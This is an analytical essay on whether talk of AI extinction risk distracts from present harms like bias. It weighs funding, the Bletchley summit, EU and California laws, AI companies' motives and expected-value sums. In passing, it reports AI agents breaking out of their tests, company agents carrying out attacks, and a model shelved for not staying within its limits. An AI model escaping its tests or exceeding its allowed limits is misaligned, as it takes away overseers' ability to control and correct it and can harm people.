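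Critics also compare the funding on each side. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the former billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders of the movements behind extinction talk, and attributes hundreds of organizations to them. If so, the extinction side had far richer patrons than most people who study biased software. This is a reason to worry about whose opinions reach the public, but the money was diverted only if it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Tallinn, who has been giving to existential-risk research for years, would probably not have funded DAIR instead. Ford might have moved money from one cause to the other, and in 2023 it increased its grants for work on present harms. These figures don't show what donors have done since.

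### The Bletchley summit

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, is the critics' best example from the period, because places and time were limited. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, limited attendance to around 100 participants and the subject to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control. The government wrote that it did not mean to "minimise" misinformation, bias and automation, but thought existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with them.

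The UK government's programme lists four discussions of risk on the first day. Misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control each had their own discussion, and the fourth covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. The chair's statement, also from the UK government, records that participants thought misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", though it also mentions substantive discussion of wider social issues.

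Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations, including trade unions and human rights groups, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI" (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). They also described it as a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, as quoted by UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions that signed the letter.

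The letter was right about the agenda, in which bias shared one session with four other subjects. The government had chosen this arrangement openly. Swoboda and colleagues, following Grunewald, defend the choice by comparing it to a climate conference, which leaves local air pollution to local authorities because climate change affects everyone. The comparison works for a school's scoring software but less well for the Kenyan workers who labeled violent text for an American company, since no single country's domestic process covers them.

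The defense also depends on what the other processes could do. Britain had set out its domestic plans in a white paper that March, which gave existing regulators principles to follow but proposed no new legal duties at first. Critics have reason to complain if one danger gets a summit and another gets only a reference to a white paper without legal force.

It is less clear that the summit took anything away from workers. Without the fear of extreme risks, Sunak would probably have held no AI summit, or one about investment, rather than one about surveillance in warehouses. The organizations also used the event to get their complaint into the news. Some participants used the language of extinction risk to describe present harms. The UK government summary of the fourth discussion, which the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake chaired, describes the social risks of existing AI as "an existential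 threat to democracy".

A House of Lords committee took up the critics' warning soon afterwards. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, images of child abuse, terrorist material and disinformation. It did not rule out a catastrophe.

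### What the laws contain

A law shows which concerns survived the negotiations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and two California bills are especially useful here. Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53 a year later.

| Measure | On present harms | On catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses, such as software that reads workers' emotions; sets duties for AI in hiring, credit, welfare and policing | Makers of the most powerful general models must test them and reduce "systemic" risks |
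| SB 1047 | Little directly; protects employees who report dangers | Safety plans, a means of shutting a model down, yearly outside audits |
| SB 53 | Little directly; protects employees who report dangers | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents |

The history of the AI Act counts against the attention claim. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, and the proposal already had rules for hiring, credit and policing. The legislators negotiated through the whole of 2023, when extinction was most in the news. They added duties for powerful general models, but they also added bans on emotion recognition at work and on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Because a law can have more clauses, the legislators did not have to remove a rule about hiring to add one about loss of control.

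The duties for general models, the newer concern, began to apply in August 2025, before most of the duties for hiring and credit software.

The two concerns competed more directly in the code of practice, which explains how makers of general models can comply with the Act. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. The final version, of July 2025, lists four risks that makers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is no longer on the list, although companies must still consider whether a model poses other risks, including to fundamental rights. The omission is defensible because the Act deals with discrimination separately when an employer or a bank uses the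 software. Companies had also pressed for a shorter list, so extinction talk was not the only possible cause. Even so, the change is a very clear example of the pattern the critics describe.

In California, bills on catastrophic risk and bills on present harms mostly proceeded independently. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Two of them protected performers from unauthorized digital copies, which the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had wanted. The union also supported SB 1047. It evidently did not expect a bill about mass casualties to hurt the chances of bills protecting actors' faces and voices, and it was right. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto partly matched the critics' arguments. Swoboda and colleagues report that he objected to the bill's focus on the largest models because it overlooked smaller, specialized ones that could be just as disruptive,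 which is close to what O'Neil says about flow charts.

Workers fared worse in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, in September. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about them and to have a person review dismissals. It seems more likely that he vetoed the bill because employers disliked it than because SB 53 had reduced his interest in regulation. He objected that SB 7's notice requirements were too broad, and on the same day he signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide.

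People on both sides ask for audits more often than any other remedy. O'Neil does audits for a living, the pause letter called for them, and SB 1047 would have required them every year. But people sometimes mean different things by an audit. An auditor of hiring software might compare how often it selects men and women with similar qualifications. An auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether a company had followed its own plan for preventing mass casualties, and could have passed a model that rejected every woman who applied for a job. Both kinds of audit need access to a company's systems and rules to stop the company from choosing a friendly auditor. A legislature that provides these for one kind makes it easier to provide them for the other. SB 53 requires large developers to say how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any.

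A clause protecting whistleblowers comes closer to serving both concerns, if it is broad enough. An engineer may notice that a model can help to make a pathogen, or that it gives worse medical advice to black patients, and she needs to be able to report either without losing her job. SB 53 mainly protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act itself, so it would help her far more in the first case than in the second. A broader clause could have been written without any loss to the people worried about catastrophe.

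### Staff and research agendas

The critics' case is stronger for experts' time than for public opinion or the number of bills. Few people understand both machine learning and legislation, and a congressional office may have only one aide who can read a technical paper. If that aide already believes loss of control is the main problem, she may neglect a bill on tenant screening without ever opposing it, and a count of votes would not show that neglect.

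In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Moskovitz gave most of his money, was helping to pay for fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service had recruited and placed in congressional offices and federal agencies to work on AI. Congress often relies on fellows paid by outsiders, and a fellow paid this way may have no interest in extinction. But a donor who funds much of the available expertise can influence which questions an office thinks to ask, without instructing anyone.

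The laws Congress has passed since then show little sign of it. Its best-known AI measure, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, addresses a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress has passed nothing comparable on loss of control. Influence on staff could still show up in hearings, in drafts or in decisions not to write a bill. To look for it, a researcher could count the work done on both subjects by offices that took a fellow and by similar offices that applied for one but did not get one.

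El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the boldest version of the institutional argument. He lists three "direct, observable consequences" of treating speculative risks like documented ones: policymakers misallocate attention and funding, dominant companies capture their regulators, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse. He illustrates the misallocation with a chart of AI companies' research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while scores on a standard test improved more slowly. The chart may show that progress is getting more expensive, but it does not show that anyone moved money from work on bias to work on extinction.

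Public funders would provide better evidence on research, because they can support work on either extinction risk or present harms. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation ran a grant program on the safety of machine learning systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy. Private donors who worry about extinction therefore helped pay for a public program, and academics tend to study what they can get grants for. But the program was not specifically about extinction, and methods for making learning systems reliable could be just as useful in hospitals or cars.

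Britain is a more troubling case. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the government announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed this body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. This put a present harm outside the main work of a public body with some of the best technical staff in any government. The government's reasons had more to do with national security and crime than with superintelligence, and the institute also set up a team on the criminal misuse of AI, including images of child abuse. But an institute created partly out of fear of losing control of AI had hired the experts, and researchers who wanted to know whether welfare software treats immigrants fairly had to look elsewhere for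 help.

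## Whether extinction talk serves the AI industry

Extinction talk could have drawn some experts away from present harms without anyone planning it, but some critics think AI companies did plan it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan calls this shift in attention a sleight of hand that is "neither accidental nor benign". He argues that executives who warn of extinction make themselves look indispensable, which brings them capital and wards off democratic oversight.

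### Five ways to profit from a warning

A company could gain in several ways from saying that AI might kill everyone, and each calls for different evidence.

| Route | How the company would gain | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers infer that anything so dangerous must be very capable | Buyers who hear the warning pay more than similar buyers who don't |
| Investment | Investors expect a company with such power to earn enormous profits | Investors value the company more highly because of the warning |
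| A seat in rule-making | Governments ask the people who understand the danger to help write the rules | Officials invite companies because of the danger, and laws follow the companies' drafts |
| Burdens on rivals | The danger justifies rules that smaller or foreign competitors can't meet | The company backs rules that cost its rivals more than itself, and opposes the reverse |
| Shifting blame | People discuss future machines instead of what the company is doing now | Warnings follow embarrassing news that has nothing to do with the danger |

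Evidence of this kind would show that companies benefit from extinction warnings, or try to. To show that they issue the warnings only for that reason, a critic would also need minutes, messages or testimony, or conduct that would be strange in people who believed them.

O'Sullivan cites OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as an example of such conduct. The board tried to dismiss Sam Altman because it doubted his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and board members had resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". The episode shows that a board set up to restrain the company could not do so once investors and staff objected. But people who believe in a danger often act against their own warnings, as doctors who smoke do.

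### Customers and investors

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues, like Bender, that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give this some support: headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs, not purchases. The warnings might put off a hospital that only needs software to schedule appointments, but impress a buyer of software that finds security flaws, who is paying for a dangerous ability. An experiment could test both cases by adding the warning to half of the sales brochures.

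Investors have more reason to care about what a system may do in ten years. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from September, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both needed new capital before going public. It describes them as treating Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a chance to look like cautious market leaders.

Whether a warning makes shares more attractive depends on what investors conclude from it. Suppose an investor comes to believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, in which case her shares will be worth nothing. To leave her expected return unchanged, the warning must also raise the profit she expects if people survive:

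required increase = 1 ÷ 0.9 − 1 ≈ 11 percent

A warning easily passes this test if it persuades an investor that AI will be twice as profitable as she had thought, but it may not if it persuades her that governments will restrict AI. O'Sullivan is probably right that talk of superintelligence supports high valuations, but the promise of a machine that can do anyone's job would support them without any mention of extinction.

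Nvidia's position does not fit this theory well. It sells the chips that AI companies use, so it would gain from almost anything that made AI look powerful. Yet its head, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the fears as trivial, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

### A seat in rule-making

Lawmakers who know little about a technology tend to consult the companies that make it. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the view of Adam Thierer, an analyst there, that leading AI companies often write the rules that govern them. Extinction warnings have helped executives get a hearing. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful systems and be able to revoke those licenses. In September 2026 he and Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, which few heads of software companies have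 done.

The best-documented case of a company influencing an AI law did not depend on talk of extinction. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to get records of OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission. In a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not in itself "a high-risk system", a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The company also objected to an amendment that would have applied the label to software whose text or pictures could pass for a person's work, and it wanted exceptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

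The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment OpenAI opposed. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that a new exemption for software that merely assists human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so nobody can say how much OpenAI achieved alone. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

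Altman's public statements make the lobbying look worse. In May 2023, the month he signed the statement on extinction, he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. A company that calls for regulation but resists specific rules deserves suspicion. But OpenAI wrote its paper before the extinction statement, and in it the company argued that AI was useful and that its own precautions were good. If anything, OpenAI got lighter rules by telling officials that its product was safe.

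### Rules that burden rivals

Rules can protect a large company because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 50%. Schneier on Security made this point in 2023 about the regulations Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for. Fortune (2024) described the same worry about California's SB 1047, that regulation would favor a few large developers "at the expense of wider competition".

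SB 1047 was poorly suited to that purpose because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The table compares what companies and their leaders had said about extinction with what they did about the bill.

| Company | On extinction | On SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Opposed it |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, signed | Opposed it unless amended |
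| Anthropic | Amodei signed | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its head, had warned of the danger for years | Musk supported it |
| Meta | Senior figures played the danger down | Registered "concerns" |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI | Its co-founder rejected the idea outright | Opposed it |

OpenAI said California's AI bill would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though it noted that members don't always share their group's position. That article predates Anthropic's final letter, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic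 risks* describes as cautious support. The Nation (2024) called the industry's resistance "a real mask-off moment" because Altman had said that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us".

The evidence for hypocrisy is stronger than the evidence for a plot. If OpenAI and Google had spread alarm to get expensive rules, they had no obvious reason to fight a bill that the alarm had helped to produce. They behaved like companies that wanted to avoid the cost of complying. Some of their staff disagreed with them, and employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. A critic could answer that OpenAI wants regulation only if it can write the rules itself, and the company's later conduct fits that view somewhat better. In 2025 it opposed SB 53 and supported a federal law to override the states'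 AI laws.

American companies now also compete with cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that such open models trail the leading American ones by little more than four months. It adds that OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The bill is the clearest case of a rule that would hurt a competitor more than the company backing it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the views about safety "are very genuinely held" even though the companies have a conflict of interest. Someone who sincerely feared a race to build superintelligence would also want fewer competitors in it, so a company's support for the bill doesn't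 show whether it is motivated by safety or by commercial advantage.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

A better test is what companies do when caution would cost them money. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A cynic would say that Anthropic kept the promise only until it became expensive. Its defenders can say that a company that stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead, as with the two companies that both skip their safety tests.

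Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" is consistent with either account. He asked for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Calling for everyone to slow down commits the caller to little until others agree, and an equal slowdown could keep the present leaders ahead. But Amodei also committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whether or not other companies did, and Altman then promised to do the same. This is a real concession if the evaluators can publish what they find.

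OpenAI gave up more. After its agents broke out of their tests, it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. A developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. The advertising theory doesn't predict that a company would withhold its newest product at such a cost. But the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI fears extinction, because another escape could also have led to lawsuits and lost customers.

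Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own companies' pauses when they renewed their calls for regulation on 30 November. OpenAI had already asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These proposals differ greatly from the 2022 paper. Because OpenAI earlier supported overriding the states, it is important to check whether any bill it backs would replace stricter state rules with national ones.

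Washington was slow to respond. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. A day later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence". President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Nvidia signed despite Huang's contempt for the warnings, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company believes.

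In October somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the bill would let regulators block a model's release if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold applies only to that power and leaves other laws in force, and California's SB 53 uses the same figures, so Zeteo is unfair to read it as permission to kill 50 people. Still, a bill limited to disasters of that size would not help a man the police arrest because of a faulty face match. It is also direct evidence that a company that warns of catastrophe wants to write the rules. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive.

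Congress may soon provide a harder test. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions proposals for mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. If a company supported a strict bill that it had not written and that could pass, the case against it would be considerably weaker.

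### Changing the subject

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers. She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The AP article also lists data centers, hacking incidents and mass surveillance among the subjects that companies would rather avoid.

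Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, argues in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that existential arguments imply a risk is not "big enough to care about" until it also threatens the most privileged people. She allows that nobody may say this out loud. Her criticism is fair when applied to a government that acts only on extinction risk, but a warning can imply the wrong priorities without anyone intending it.

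The timing of extinction warnings could be evidence of intent. If executives talked more about extinction in the week after a copyright lawsuit or a report on water use, they would seem to be changing the subject. The warnings of September 2026 are less useful as evidence because they followed attacks by the companies' own agents, and a sincere person would also have spoken up after those.

If the companies hoped to distract voters from present harms, they failed. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

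### Who else warns, and who denies

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the fullest case against the claim that people warn of extinction to serve the AI industry. He argues that people with no stake in an AI company are just as worried as those with one. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more.

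He also lists people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Some executives held their views before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017 he hired an adviser who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

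Some of this evidence is weaker than Alexander suggests. He says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had spent ten years at Google. People who care about safety may also be more likely to answer surveys about AI. Even so, the evidence makes it very unlikely that the warnings began for purely commercial reasons. Alexander goes too far, though, when he calls all the stories of corporate benefit "clearly false", because Amodei can have believed in the danger since 2013 and still profit from talking about it now. The quarrel with Brockman also suggests that people in the same company had different motives.

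Some of the loudest attacks on extinction talk come from people who profit from AI. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published a long one on the firm's website in June 2023. He used an economists' story about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they could then sell alcohol illegally at a high price. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in killer AI, and the bootleggers are companies that want the government to protect them from competition. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, as he says the big banks did when Congress reformed banking after the 2008 crash.

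Critics of extinction talk can't easily treat him as an ally. He counts "AI ethicists" among those who are "paid to be doomers", which would cover many people who study biased software, and he also dismisses concerns about hate speech, lost jobs and inequality. According to Transformer, his firm owned part of OpenAI, so it stood to profit from the company whose head was giving the warnings. He does add that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

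Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, sounded much more like the critics in 2023 when he urged governments to concentrate on current problems rather than speculative future ones. Meta was giving away its models for others to build on, and limits on powerful models would have threatened that strategy. If Altman's business interests are grounds for calling his extinction warnings a ruse, as critics argue, then Meta's interests are grounds for saying the same of Clegg's concern for current problems.

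### A theory that fits everything

The claim that AI companies talk about extinction out of self-interest is hard to refute when critics interpret every response as self-interested. They can call a warning about extinction advertising, and a denial of the danger an attempt to avoid regulation. They can say that a company supports a bill to crush competitors, that opposing the bill is hypocritical, and that a pause is for publicity. Each explanation may be right in a particular case, but if a theory could explain anything a company does, the company's actual behavior is not evidence for it.

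Evidence favors a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Suppose a critic thinks it equally likely that a company warns purely for profit or out of real concern. If companies of both kinds would issue a warning 80 percent of the time, hearing one should leave her at 50 percent. Withholding a finished model is different. If a company out for profit alone would do so 10 percent of the time and a concerned one 40 percent of the time, then after it happens

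chance of pure profit = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 20 percent

The figures are invented, and the critic may dispute them. If she thinks the threat of lawsuits would lead even a purely commercial company to withhold the model 30 percent of the time, the answer rises to about 43 percent. But she has to explain why she chose 30 percent, and other people can check her reasons.

She could also narrow the claim. "OpenAI supports AI rules only when its competitors would bear more of the cost" names a company and a benefit, and one well-documented exception would refute it. Or she could drop the question of sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, grants that people at AI companies believe what they say and that their talk "isn’t just marketing hype". But he denies that their belief is a reason for anyone else to share it, since nearly everyone in AI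 safety belongs to the same Rationalist community. Prospect likewise suggests that the industry cultivated a myth about its own genius and then came to believe it. This version of the criticism is consistent with people resigning and losing their shares. It no longer alleges a con, but it keeps the more useful complaint that a small group with similar views and large financial interests has too much influence.

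### Money from foundations

Donors can have influence without selling anything. O'Sullivan argues that the idea of superintelligence spread because effective altruism, a wealthy movement, paid for research on it and placed people in government. He quotes Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency, on how effective altruists could "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions".

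The sums are large for policy research. In 2019 Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, committed $55 million to start a center at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security. Politico reported in 2023 that it had given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Matheny then led, for work on AI and biological threats. RAND staff had also helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. The Horizon Institute, whose fellows work in Congress with Open Philanthropy's support, answered such criticism by saying its program doesn't pursue particular policy goals and includes people with a range of views on existential risk.

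That answer addresses the charge that donors give fellows orders, but a program can also influence policy through whom it selects. Horizon could publish its applicants' views on AI risk, without names, next to those of the people it chose. If the two groups held similar views, critics would have much less reason to object.

Some philanthropic donors also had ties to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety, and disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, who later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. So some people who funded research on extinction also stood to profit if Anthropic, which warns of extinction, did well. But Tallinn signed the pause letter even though a pause would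 have held up his own investment.

People who want less regulation spend heavily too. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Anyone who distrusts a position because rich people fund it would have to distrust his too.

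### What a proven motive would show

If a court case revealed that the head of an AI company had told his staff to talk about extinction because it raised the share price, readers would be right to ignore his estimates of the danger from then on, and to look for advantages to his company in any bill he proposed. His customers and investors might have grounds to sue.

But the message would not affect Bengio's reasons or the argument about instrumental convergence, which Bostrom published years before the company had anything to sell. Someone who sells burglar alarms has a motive to exaggerate crime, which is a reason to check the police figures rather than assume there is no risk.

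Much of the recent evidence about dangerous behavior in AI systems comes from tests that companies run on unreleased models, and outsiders have to take their word for the results. The companies' motives therefore matter a great deal. A company may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors, or play down its faults to get it on sale. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that companies should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. As long as OpenAI judges the strength of that case itself, the public has reason to question its motives. Those motives would matter less if evaluators whom OpenAI did not choose could repeat the tests and publish the results.

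## Whether the argument needs catastrophe to be unlikely

Critics who call extinction talk a distraction are saying that it draws attention away from present harms and that it deserves less attention than it gets. If a nurse leaves a patient with a sprained wrist to help one whose heart has stopped, the second patient draws her attention away from the first, but nobody would call him a distraction, because he needs it more. Surveys and counts of laws can help show whether attention has moved, but whether it should have depends partly on how dangerous AI is. A critic therefore needs either a view of the risk or a reason to think the risk doesn't matter.

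Some critics openly base their ranking of AI's dangers on a forecast. Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent dangers, because resources were shrinking and general intelligence seemed remote. It repeated a remark credited to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This is an honest way to argue, but forecasts go out of date. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as a normal human technician. Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance* lists an essay of theirs from August 2026 with a more cautious title, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

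El Louadi also bases the charge of distraction on improbability. He classes lost jobs, bias and concentrated power as observable risks and superintelligence as a speculative one. He argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more skeptical that one is near. Those years are weaker evidence than he thinks, because I. J. Good's theory did not predict an explosion until a machine could design better machines, and for most of that period none came close.

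### A sum with lives on both sides

One way to rank the two concerns is to ask what the same effort would achieve on each. Take a unit of effort, such as $1 million or a year's work by a small team. It does more good on present harms if

lives saved there > cut in the probability of extinction × lives at stake

Suppose it would save 100 lives if someone spent it on present harms. About 8 billion people are alive, so the two uses break even when the cut is

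100 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in 100 million

The break-even figure is a reduction of one in 80 million in the probability of extinction. If the same effort would reduce the probability by more, working on extinction has the higher expected value. This calculation counts only people now alive, and including future generations would lower the break-even figure further.

The figure is a reduction in the risk, not the risk itself. A donor could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still give her money to people wronged by software, because she thinks nothing she could pay for would change that chance. El Louadi comes close to this position when he rates the tractability of superintelligent misalignment (how much anyone can do about it) as near zero. Another donor might think the danger is real but decades away, and that her money will achieve more once engineers have the dangerous machines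 to work on.

The case for focusing on present harms doesn't strictly need catastrophe to be unlikely. If it relies on unlikelihood alone, though, the risk must be very low. A total risk below 1 in 80 million would be enough, because nobody can cut a risk by more than the whole of it. The expert forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were less worried than the AI experts, gave a median of 0.38 percent, about 300,000 times as high.

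Most of the harms in the five books are not deaths, which makes the left side of the sum hard to fill in. Sarah Wysocki lost her job, and Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters. To do the sum, someone has to decide how many dismissals or wrongful arrests are as bad as one death. If a program prevents 10,000 wrongful refusals of credit, and 1,000 of those are as bad as one death, the program counts as saving 10 lives and the break-even cut falls to 1 in 800 million. Many people will find any such exchange rate arbitrary or offensive.

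### Objections to the sum

Nobody can measure how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that neither past cases nor a tested theory supports estimates of extinction probability, and their objection applies even more strongly to estimates of a small change in that probability. Suppose the risk is 1 percent, and a $10 billion research program would remove a tenth of it. If every dollar does equal good, each $1 million cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million, which is worth 800 lives on average. If the program would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the same $1 million is worth 8 lives. Spending on extinction risk therefore comes out well ahead of the 100 lives under the first guess and well behind under the second, and no experiment available today can show which guess is closer to the truth.

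The sum also seems to let tiny probabilities of vast losses justify anything. Suppose a stranger asks a charity for $1 million to stop a secret plot to wipe out humanity. He is almost certainly lying, but if the charity gives his story one chance in a million, paying him would save an expected 8,000 lives. By that sum, the charity would have to pay him before it bought any vaccines. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

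The stranger example is a good reason not to act on the sum alone, but some small probabilities are worth acting on. One inspector at a nuclear power plant has a tiny chance of preventing a meltdown. Governments still hire inspectors, because inspection as a whole makes a real difference and each inspector contributes a small part of it. The stranger's probability is small because his whole story is probably false. Safety research is like inspection if the danger is anywhere near Evan Hubinger's 10 percent and the research works, but like the stranger's story if the danger is a fantasy. Critics who raise this objection therefore still have to consider how likely the danger is, which they might have hoped to avoid.

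Safety work might even raise the risk. Research that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and the sales help pay for a more powerful one. Suppose $1 million has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 10 million and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, this cuts the risk by 2 in 100 million, which is equivalent to saving 160 lives. If the chances are 55 and 45 percent, the figure falls to 80. Changing a guess by five percentage points is therefore enough to move the result from above the 100 lives to below it.

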